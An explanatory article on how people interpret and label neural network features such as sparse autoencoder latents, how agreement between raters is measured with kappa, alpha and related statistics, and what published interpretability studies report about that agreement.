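# How Far People Agree When They Interpret Neural Network Features, and How Often They See Patterns That Are Not There

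## What is a person asked to judge when interpreting a network feature?

To interpret a feature, a person looks at what makes a unit inside a neural network respond and decides what the unit stands for. They usually see a page of the text or image examples on which the unit responded most strongly. They then label the theme in a few words, such as "Arabic script", or score how clear it is. Researchers use these judgments to compare methods for decomposing networks, and to check the language models that now write many of the labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, treat human judgment as the gold standard and accept a language model's scores only to the extent that they match human scores. The reliability of human judgment depends on whether different people interpret the same page the same way, and on how often they would find a theme in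 whatever page they were shown.

### Activations, neurons and latents

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate list for every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that these raw numbers are opaque to people. To interpret them, a person has to find a part that makes sense on its own.

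The obvious thing to interpret is a neuron, a single computing unit whose output is one number in the list, but many neurons are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their preferred explanation was superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several properties.

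If that is right, the thing to look for is a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that someone proposes to stand for one property of the input. The usual tool for finding candidates is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

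x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation list at one token, b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction in the dictionary, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both the gap between x and the sum and large or numerous f's, so nearly all the f's are zero at any one token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and their largest dictionary had 131,072. Many authors call latents "features", which assumes that each one stands for one property, but the rater still has to find out whether it does.

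The case for latents over neurons is in dispute again. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) notes that few current tools build on neurons, but *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in a modern language model have one dominant role, which a short description captures. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise sparse autoencoders, has moved its priorities away from breaking whole networks into readable parts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The rating problem remains with neurons, because a neuron's page of examples looks much like a latent's and the reader has the same decisions to make.

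### How the examples reach the rater

A researcher builds the page for one latent by running the network over a large body of text, recording the latent's activation at every token, and keeping the tokens with the highest activations. The page shows each of these tokens highlighted in a short window of surrounding text, and these windows are called the top-activating examples. On the public website described in Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the page also shows the output words that the latent makes more or less likely, often a label from a language model, and a box where visitors can test the latent on their own text.

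Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million latents and other directions, which is too many for people to rate more than a sample. The examples for each latent also come from a sample of text. For one latent, Neuronpedia lists the source as 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a million would have roughly three examples in a collection of that size.

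Showing only the strongest examples can also make a unit's meaning look more consistent than it is. Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons with mixed meanings appear to have a single meaning at their highest activations but not at lower ones. They therefore divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Many pages of examples still show only the highest activations.

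### Ten snippets and three readings

Suppose the page for some latent shows these ten snippets, invented for the purpose, with the active token in bold:

1. cleared 1.96 **metres** at the second attempt
2. kicked for home with 200 **metres** to run
3. a personal best of 140 **kilos** in the snatch
4. a stage of 187 **kilometres** through heavy rain
5. scored from 12 **yards** after the keeper spilled it
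6. won by three **lengths** at Ascot
7. finished 0.4 **seconds** behind the leader
8. carried the ball 60 **yards** before the tackle
9. trailing by 11 **points** at half-time
10. simmer the bones in 2 **litres** of water

Rater A writes "units of measurement". Rater B writes "numbers in sports reports". Rater C writes "no pattern".

C disagrees with the other two about whether there is a pattern at all. C may have missed the themes, or may have seen both and rejected them because the points in snippet 9 are hardly a unit of measurement and the stock in snippet 10 is not sport. We can't tell from the answer "no pattern" whether C was careless or strict.

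A and B differ partly in wording. B wrote "numbers", but the highlighted token is always the word after the number. If B meant something like "quantities", then A and B described snippets 1 to 8 in the same way, and someone who compared only the words in their labels would record a disagreement where there is almost none.

The rest of the disagreement is about breadth. A's label includes recipes and building plans but leaves out points and goals, while B's does the reverse. Ten snippets with one exception on each side can't show which label is better, and there may be no neutral way to decide how broad a single theme can be. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in one language model (a pole is one end of a neuron's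 range) have one main job, but adds that the figure depends on what the reader counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one theme or two.

### Four tasks under one name

Raters A, B and C decided whether there was a pattern and named it at the same time. Published studies include both of these tasks, along with scoring and prediction, and often use "interpreting" for all four.

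The most basic of the four judgments is whether a set of examples has any pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026), a study of SAE latents in a video model, uses five video clips for each candidate latent and keeps an observation only when a visible pattern recurs in all five. Most studies let the rater decide what counts as a pattern. A rater can also conclude too soon that there is no pattern. Bricken and colleagues had a latent that fired on some strings of base64, a way of writing computer data in letters and digits, with no obvious rule for which ones. When they decoded the strings, they found that the latent preferred those that contained ordinary text.

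A person naming a feature has no list of permitted answers, so comparing two names requires a further judgment about whether they mean the same thing. Language models now do much of the naming. A common approach is to collect the examples on which a latent is active and ask a language model for a label that covers them. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this approach for general readers.

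In scoring, the rater gives a number instead of a free answer, either for how clear the pattern is or for how well a given label fits. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues used a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The rater first forms an interpretation, then gives points for confidence in it, for how consistently the highlighted tokens match it, for how well the latent's effect on the output matches it, and for how specific it is. The total therefore mixes several judgments, including whether the rater can find a pattern at all. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis. B's narrower label would probably get more points than A's for being specific. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a simpler design, in which two researchers rate on a five-point scale how well a finished interpretation fits each of 40 SAE features. Those raters did not have to find a pattern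 themselves, and seeing the label first may change what a person sees.

In prediction, the judge predicts which new inputs will activate the unit. Of the four tasks, only this one has a right answer that a researcher can check without asking another person, because the network computes the activation. Paulo and Belrose describe several versions. In detection, the judge reads a label and decides whether a new passage contains any token that activates the unit. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether one highlighted token activates it. In simulation, the judge estimates how strongly the unit activates at a given token.

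Paulo and Belrose's own test does not use labels. The rater sees five snippets of 32 tokens, four that activate the latent and one intruder that does not, and tries to pick the intruder. Random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that the highlighting does not identify it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, people picked the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest part of the latent's activation range. Paulo and Belrose argue that a person may grasp what a latent responds to without being able to put it in a short phrase, and such a person can still choose correctly in this test. However, a correct choice does not reveal which regularity the rater noticed.

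Prediction also turns differences of wording and breadth into something testable. Suppose the invented latent in fact fires on any noun that comes straight after a number. All ten snippets fit that rule, and none of the three raters wrote it down. Four new snippets separate the labels:

| New snippet | "Units of measurement" | "Numbers in sports reports" | The latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a parcel of 3 **kilos** | active | silent | active |
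| won by 4 **goals** | silent | active | active |
| hired three **lawyers** | silent | silent | active |
| gives distances in **metres** | active | silent | silent |

A's label is right once and B's twice. Both labels would have looked excellent against random passages, most of which contain neither measurements nor sport. A prediction score depends heavily on the inputs the experimenter chooses. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy for their neuron descriptions, but that figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is the easier test.

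### Researchers, crowdworkers and domain experts

Researchers do much of the rating themselves because they are available, know what a latent is, and can read a crowded page of statistics. Paulo and Belrose did their own rating. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which came from latents and which from neurons. This blinding mattered because researchers often have a stake in their latents looking clear. But with only one rater, the study could not measure agreement between raters.

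Crowdworkers are people recruited online and paid to do short tasks. They have no stake in the method, and a study can afford enough of them to see how far independent readers diverge, but they may be less careful or less practised. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which is about coding texts for social science rather than interpreting network features, 165 crowdworkers coded 20 texts per task, a limit meant to reduce fatigue. They agreed with other human coders less than those coders agreed among themselves. Some feature studies recruit lay raters locally instead. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, had three university annotators with high-school-level English each make 450 predictions about when latents would be active.

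Domain experts, such as a physician reading clinical notes or a chemist reading reaction descriptions, have professional knowledge of the inputs. They can recognise a theme that has no everyday name, much as knowing how to decode base64 made it possible to find the rule behind a latent that had seemed arbitrary. They are scarce and expensive, which limits what a study can measure. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of people labelling opinions in text, the expert's annotations were of the highest quality, but there was only one expert, so agreement between experts could not be measured.

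### Agreement and correctness

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, independent raters give the same judgment on the same item. Researchers often report it as kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Correctness depends instead on whether a judgment matches the network. If all three raters had written "units of measurement" under the ten snippets, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong about the lawyers. People who share a language and everyday categories can easily make the same mistake, particularly when they see the same ten examples.

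Reports sometimes give a rate of agreement where a reader may expect a rate of accuracy. In the annotator study for *C²R*, people's predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. This supports using the model in place of the annotators, but it doesn't measure how often either was right, because the rate would be just as high if both misjudged the same latents.

For existence, naming and scoring, studies can often report only agreement between raters, unless they include control sets of randomly drawn examples that raters cannot tell from the real ones. Labels can also be tested, because they imply predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature description as a hypothesis and grades the evidence for it. Selected activating examples alone count as weak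 evidence, however many people endorse the label. Correct predictions on unseen inputs, both active and silent, count as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence comes from testing the label on inputs chosen to expose its errors, such as the metres without a number.

Unlike agreement, disagreement between two labels shows that one of them is wrong, even before anyone runs the network. For the parcel of 3 kilos, A's label implies that the latent is active and B's implies that it is silent.

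## How is agreement between raters measured, and when do the statistics mislead?

Two raters who sort the same features into "has a pattern" and "no pattern" can agree on a yes, agree on a no, or split. The simplest statistic, percent agreement, is the share of features on which they gave the same answer:

Po = (both yes + both no) / N

Here N is the number of features. Po is easy to interpret, but it can be high even when one rater has not looked at the features. The statistics text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which observer A answers yes to 20 of 100 cases. Observer B also answers yes to 20, including 10 of the cases where A said yes. Observer C answers no to all 100. B and C each agree with A 80% of the time, although C could have given those answers without looking at any of the cases.

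Raw percentage agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. Two people who choose at random will agree half the time when there are two answers and a third of the time when there are three (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). A raw percentage from a yes-or-no task therefore can't be compared with one from a task with more options.

### Subtracting chance

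Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two raters and a fixed list of answers, removes the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected if the raters answered independently, each at their own overall rate of yes. If one rater says yes to a share a of the features and the other to a share b, then Pe = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The numerator of kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below it. In the textbook example, kappa is 0.38 between A and B and 0 between A and C.

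Scott's pi uses the same formula but pools the two raters' totals before calculating chance agreement. With p = (a + b)/2, the expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)². The two statistics differ when one rater is more lenient than the other. If the lenient rater approves 30 of 40 features and the strict one approves only 10 of those 30, they agree on 20 features, so Po is 0.5. Kappa is 0.20 and pi is 0, because kappa uses each rater's own approval rate and gets a chance agreement of 0.375, while pi uses the pooled rate and gets 0.5.

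Artstein and Poesio recommend pi, or Krippendorff's alpha (below), for judging whether a rating procedure is reproducible, because a new rater may be lenient or strict, and that variation is part of the unreliability. They see kappa as useful for judging how strongly agreement between particular raters supports their shared answer. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", their agreement is better evidence than that of two like-minded analysts. In practice, pi and kappa are usually close, and the gap shrinks as raters are added.

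For three or more raters, the standard choice is Fleiss' kappa, which works with pairs. If n raters judge feature i, and n_ic of them give answer c, then the share of rater pairs that agree on that feature is

P_i = Σ_c n_ic(n_ic − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where Σ_c means a sum over the possible answers. On the page of ten sports and recipe snippets, raters A and B saw a pattern and C did not, so one pair in three agreed and P_i is 1/3. Po is the average of P_i over all features. Pe is Σ_c p_c², where p_c is the share of all the answers given that were c. Despite its name, this statistic extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio describe decades of papers that confuse the two. A paper that reports "kappa" for five raters usually means Fleiss'.

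Fleiss' formula needs the same number of ratings for every feature, which crowdworkers rarely provide. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (Nørregaard and Derczynski, 2022) shows that averaging P_i over the features with at least two ratings gives an unbiased estimate of percent agreement, as long as ratings are missing for reasons unrelated to how much raters would have agreed. If raters skip confusing features, the estimate will be too high. Nørregaard and Derczynski leave an unbiased chance correction for such data to future work.

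### The prevalence problem

Correcting for chance agreement has a side effect that matters a great deal for feature ratings. Suppose two raters judge 40 features and agree on 37. Of the other three, one rater says yes to two and the other says yes to the remaining one.

| Sample | Both yes | Both no | Split | Po | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 19 | 18 | 3 | 0.925 | 0.500 | 0.85 |
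| Lopsided | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0.925 | 0.9275 | −0.03 |

In the lopsided sample, one rater says yes to 39 features and the other to 38. Two raters who said yes at those rates would agree by chance on (39/40)(38/40) + (1/40)(2/40) = 0.9275 of the features, slightly more than the 0.925 on which these two agreed. Kappa is therefore −0.0025/0.0725, or about −0.03. Percent agreement is the same in both samples, but kappa is just below zero in this one and near the top of its range in the other.

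Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace the description of this paradox to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti. It is likely to arise with a sample of SAE latents, because nearly all the answers will be yes if most of the latents look interpretable or if the raters are inclined to call them interpretable.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that the problem is Pe, kappa's estimate of chance agreement. The argument starts from raters who are right equally often whether or not a pattern is present. Percent agreement between two such raters does not depend on prevalence, but kappa does. By Gwet's formulas, two raters who are each right 96% of the time agree on about 92% of features in any sample. Their kappa is 0.85 if half the features have a pattern, 0.51 if 95%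 do, and 0 if all do. Gwet concludes that kappa overestimates chance agreement, because its formula treats every answer as a possible guess, whereas real raters guess only on the items they are unsure of.

Artstein and Poesio think this behaviour is correct. When one answer is very common, raters can agree often without discriminating between cases, so the test of reliability is whether they agree on the rare answer. They show that when disagreements are also rare, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's rare answers that the other rater also gave. In the lopsided sample that share is zero, because the two raters said "no" three times in total and never about the same feature.

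These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gwet wants a number that describes the raters, while kappa describes how well they sorted one particular sample. We can't tell from the lopsided table how good the raters are, since it could come from two careful people rating an unusually clear set of features or from two people who approve of almost everything. Kappa is also very unstable for a table like this. If one of the 37 joint approvals had been a joint rejection, kappa would be 0.36, and if two had been, it would be 0.53.

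### Proposed remedies

Gwet's remedy, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. It assumes that a rater who does not know the answer flips a fair coin, so a pair with at least one guesser agrees half the time. It estimates the share of such pairs from how evenly the answers are spread, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of yes answers. Half of that, 2p(1 − p), replaces Pe. AC1 is 0.92 for the lopsided sample, where the new chance term is only 0.07, and 0.85 for the balanced sample, the same as kappa.

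Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two independent raters with the same p would *disagree*. For a given percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the sample gets more lopsided, when a chance correction should make it fall. In their most extreme example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and disagree on 20%, the most those totals allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because the "true" value against which Gwet measured bias came from the same model of guessing as AC1.

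The objection is especially serious for features, because one of the main worries about human interpretation is that people see patterns everywhere, and raters who did so would get a high AC1. Two raters who each said yes at random 95% of the time, without ever looking at a page, would have an AC1 of about 0.90.

Other single-number corrections have a similar weakness. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is 2Po − 1, which only rescales percent agreement, so it is 0.85 for both samples. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the raters' totals. It performed better than the alternatives across their scenarios. It is 0.86 for the balanced sample and 0.92 for the lopsided one, but it is also 0.90 for the two raters who never looked.

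A more informative repair, which Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested, is to report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + splits)

negative agreement = 2 × both no / (2 × both no + splits)

The balanced sample scores 0.93 and 0.92. The lopsided one scores 0.96 and 0, and readers can see immediately from the zero where the problem is. Reporting the four counts also shows this and lets readers compute whichever statistic they prefer.

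None of this makes up for a sample in which one answer is rare. Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that each answer should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If raters judge N features and a share p of their answers are no, N × p² must be at least 5. With 40 features, about 14 would have to be judged patternless, and if only 10% were, the study would need 500 features. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a sample in which both answers are common. *From Input to Output* used 40 SAE features chosen to span low, middle and high scores, and the two raters' pass decisions matched on 37 of them. That level of agreement gave a kappa of 0.826 only because passes and failures were both common.

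### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a disagreement just as bad as a 1 against a 5. For scores with an order, Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that allows partial credit:

κw = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij

O_ij is the share of features that one rater scored i and the other scored j. E_ij is the share expected if the raters scored independently, and w_ij is the penalty for that pair of scores. In quadratic-weighted kappa the penalty is (i − j)², so a two-point gap is penalized four times as heavily as a one-point gap. This version of kappa suits two raters using a short scale, such as a five-point rating of how well a label fits.

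The intraclass correlation suits longer scales, such as a 14-point rubric, and any number of raters. It splits the variation in the scores into parts:

ICC = V_f / (V_f + V_r + V_e)

V_f is the variance from real differences between features, V_r is the variance from some raters scoring higher overall than others, and V_e is the remaining variance. This is the "absolute agreement" version. A "consistency" version leaves out V_r, and other versions describe the average of several raters' scores instead of one rater's. Papers don't always say which version they used.

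*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that for yes-or-no ratings, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa can each be read as an intraclass correlation under a different model. The prevalence problem also affects the intraclass correlation. If a sample contains only very clear features, V_f is small, and the intraclass correlation can be low even if no two raters ever differ by more than one point.

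Rank correlation measures only whether raters put the features in the same order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's rank in one rater's list and its rank in the other's. Tied features share an average rank, and the statistic is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is the right tool if the only question is which features are clearer than which.

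It can't detect a difference in level, as when one rater scores six features 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and another scores each feature two points higher.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.29 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | −0.10 |

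If a score of 4 or more counts as interpretable, the first rater finds none of the six features interpretable and the second finds four. Anyone who wants to report what fraction of latents people can interpret needs a statistic from the lower half of the table.

Some papers also report how often raters came within one point of each other. On a five-point scale, two raters scoring at random would be that close 52% of the time, and more often if both favoured the middle.

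The last statistic in the table, Krippendorff's alpha, is the most general of them all:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between the ratings that different raters gave to the same feature. De is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole pool, across all features. For the six features, the two scores for each feature differ by 2, so with squared differences Do is 4. De is 3.64, and alpha is 1 − 4/3.64, or −0.10. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. If it is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, so it is a sensible default for crowdworker studies where each person sees only some of the features.

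In prediction tasks, a study can compare how often raters were right with how often guessing would be right, so agreement statistics are not the main result.

### Labels in free text

These formulas need a fixed list of answers, so they don't fit labels that raters write themselves. Nearly every such label is unique, so exact matching would put Po close to zero and would count "units of measurement" and "measurement units" as a disagreement. Chance agreement is also hard to define, because nobody knows how often two people would write equivalent labels by luck.

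One way to compare written labels is to have a judge, either a person or a language model, decide whether two labels mean the same thing. The match rate depends on how strict the judge is. A judge who accepts any overlap would match "units of measurement" with "numbers in sports reports", but a judge who requires the same scope would not. To get a baseline, a researcher can mix in shuffled pairs, whose labels come from different features, without telling the judge which pairs are which. If 70% of the real pairs and 20% of the shuffled pairs match, the chance-corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.63. Without the shuffled pairs, vague labels such as "common nouns" would make agreement look too high, because they match labels for many different features.

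The judge is also a rater and can be unreliable. *From Input to Output* had two language models separately score the same SAE feature interpretations, using the same evidence and rules. Their pass decisions matched 87.1% of the time for descriptions of a feature's effect on the output, and 80.4% of the time for explanations of how its inputs and outputs were connected. A label-matching study that relies on one model cannot show how much its result depends on that model.

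Embedding similarity gives a degree of agreement rather than a yes-or-no verdict. An embedding model turns each label into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the researcher measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A similarity of 0.90 means little by itself, since unrelated labels may score 0.80. Alpha can correct for this baseline, with distance defined as one minus similarity. If the average distance is 0.10 for labels of the same feature and 0.20 for labels in general, alpha is only 0.5. But Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance measures give different alphas for the same data, and it is often unclear which measure is the natural one. Embedding similarity may also miss a small difference in wording that changes which tokens a label picks out, such as the difference between "numbers before a unit" and "units after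 a number".

Raters can also discuss the differences between their labels and merge them into an agreed list of themes. This may well produce better labels, but the resulting agreement is not evidence of reliability. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff requires at least three raters who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Discussion breaks that independence, and so does settling hard cases by majority vote. Long-term collaborators are a problem even if they never confer, because knowing what the research is for may lead them to agree. The merged list is still useful if new raters independently apply it to features that nobody has discussed. These raters choose from fixed answers, so kappa can be used again, but they can't report a theme that the list lacks.

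Raters' labels can also be compared by what they predict for each snippet. Each prediction is either "active" or "silent", so the agreement formulas apply. The result depends on which snippets are tested. The labels "units of measurement" and "numbers in sports reports" give the same prediction for eight of the ten original snippets, but for only one of the four new ones.

### What counts as high agreement

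Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Landis and Koch's word | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | above 0.8 |
| Substantial | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| Moderate | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| Fair | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| Slight | from 0 to 0.2 |
| Poor | below 0 |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for only 43% of the patients from Winnipeg. This gives a kappa of about 0.21, which counts as "fair" agreement.

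Other fields are much stricter. Artstein and Poesio describe a convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, in which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, whose early work is the source of those cut-offs, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.65 counts as "substantial" under the looser convention but is too low for even a tentative conclusion under the content-analysis one. Artstein and Poesio say that deciding what level is adequate remains "little more than a black art".

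The words also hide the effect of prevalence. Agreement between the two raters who are each right 96% of the time is "almost perfect" when half the features have a pattern and "moderate" when 95% do. Authors use the words loosely, too. *From Input to Output* calls agreement on one three-way label substantial, but its kappa of 0.576 is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale.

Applying the bands to AC1 makes even less sense. AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data, so switching statistics can raise a result by one or two bands with no change in the ratings. Vach and Gerke trace the use of the bands for AC1 to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also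 advises against this use.

How much agreement a feature study needs depends on how the ratings will be used. With a large sample, a modest kappa may be enough to show that one training method gives clearer latents than another on average, but it does not justify trusting one person's label for one latent in a safety investigation.

### Confidence intervals for 30 to 50 features

Studies of features often rest on a few dozen items, and an agreement statistic from so few is imprecise. A simple approximation for the standard error of Cohen's kappa is

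SE = √(Po(1 − Po) / N) / (1 − Pe)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the balanced sample of 40 features, the standard error is 0.083 and the interval runs from 0.69 to the maximum of 1. The interval is wider when agreement is middling. With Po at 0.75 and Pe at 0.5, kappa is 0.50 and the intervals are:

| Features rated | 95% interval for a kappa of 0.50 |
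|---|---|
| 30 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.74 |

With 30 features, the data are consistent with agreement anywhere from "slight" to "almost perfect". Narrowing the confidence interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 290 features. Showing that kappa is significantly above zero adds little because, as Artstein and Poesio stress, nobody doubts that raters do better than chance. The important question is how far they fall short of perfect agreement.

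In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, Cicchetti and Fleiss (1977) used simulations to show that the standard methods for weighted kappa need between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. Forty features may therefore be enough for a short scale but too few for a long one.

Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping to get an interval for alpha, and the same method works for most of the other statistics. The researcher draws N features at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrapping fails for the lopsided sample because that sample contains no joint rejections. No redrawn sample can contain one either, so the recomputed kappa never rises above zero. The simple formula also fails,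 because it gives an interval wider than the whole scale. Percent agreement is more stable, and its interval for 37 agreements out of 40 is about 80% to 97%.

Software can also give the wrong confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the usual variance formula, which is built into SPSS and other packages, is not valid for calculating one.

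Even a correct confidence interval normally accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of features. The standard formulas ignore uncertainty from the choice of raters, as Gwet notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008). If two colleagues rate 40 latents, the interval describes how well the same two people would agree on other latents from the same dictionary. Two strangers might agree much less, and having the colleagues rate more latents would not reveal this.

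## How much do raters agree about features and their labels?

Published kappas for human ratings of network units range from 0.58 to 0.86. They come from a handful of small studies, each of which gave raters a different task. Some raters decided whether a group of words had a theme, some judged an interpretation that a system had already written, and some used a word cloud to guess a model's output. None of these studies reports how often two people write equivalent labels after independently looking at the same examples, though most readers would take "interpreting a feature" to mean writing such a label.

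### Deciding whether there is a pattern

The oldest of these figures comes from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022). Its units were clusters of words, not latents or neurons. Dalvi and colleagues ran BERT (a language model Google released in 2018) over news text, recorded its final-layer activations for about 210,000 words, and grouped words with similar activations into 1,000 clusters. The same word can fall into more than one cluster because activations depend on context.

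Three annotators examined a random 279 of the clusters, each shown as a word cloud alongside the sentences the words came from. They answered yes, no or "can't judge" when asked whether the cluster was meaningful and, if it had a close neighbour in the clustering tree, whether the two could merge into a larger meaningful group. In the final tally, they judged 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful and 142 of 187 pairs (75.9%) suitable to merge. All 279 clusters came from BERT, so these rates don't show how often the annotators would have found meaning in an arbitrary group of words.

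Raters had 91.7% agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. On merging, agreement was lower, at 82.1%, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha was within 0.01 of kappa in both cases. Kappa was higher for merging because of the prevalence problem. Most answers about meaningfulness were yes, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 0.79, compared with about 0.50 for merging, as calculated from the published figures.

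A more serious problem is that the 0.61 probably overstates how much the annotators agreed. The appendix compares each annotator with a consolidated answer rather than with the other annotators. The team reached that answer by resolving the annotators' disagreements, so each annotator's own answer helped decide it.

The size of the effect depends on how the team combined the annotators' answers. Each annotator differed from the combined result on 8.3% of clusters. If the team took a majority vote on yes-or-no answers, the three annotators must have split two to one on about 25% of clusters. Only one of the three pairs agrees in such a split, so pairs would have agreed on about 83% of all clusters, and kappa would have been about 0.2. A different rule would give a different number, but 0.61 is not the agreement between two people working independently.

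Results on the intruder test that Paulo and Belrose ran on SAE latents also depend on whether there is a pattern, but raters aren't asked whether they see one. For a third of the 56 latents, people picked out the snippet that did not activate the latent more than 80% of the time, and for one in seven they did so less than 30% of the time. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two raters' accuracies correlated at 0.87 (95% interval roughly 0.77 to 0.93).

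A correlation of 0.87 is impressively high, perhaps too high to take at face value, because each latent had only three to five prompts, too few to measure its accuracy precisely. If the latents' true accuracies were spread evenly between chance and perfect, and two equally skilled people each saw a different set of four prompts per latent, their scores would correlate at only about 0.5. Most likely, both raters saw the same prompts, so an unusually easy prompt raised both scores together. In that case, the correlation shows that the raters found the same prompts easy, but it is weaker evidence that they would rank the latents the same way on new examples.

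### Judging an interpretation that someone else wrote

The highest kappas for SAE latents come from *From Input to Output*. An automated agent wrote three descriptions of each latent: what kind of text activates it, which output words become more likely when a researcher amplifies it, and how the two are connected. In the paper's example, words such as "cat" and "kitten" activate a latent, and amplifying it makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The agent would describe the connection as a shift from cats to affectionate language.

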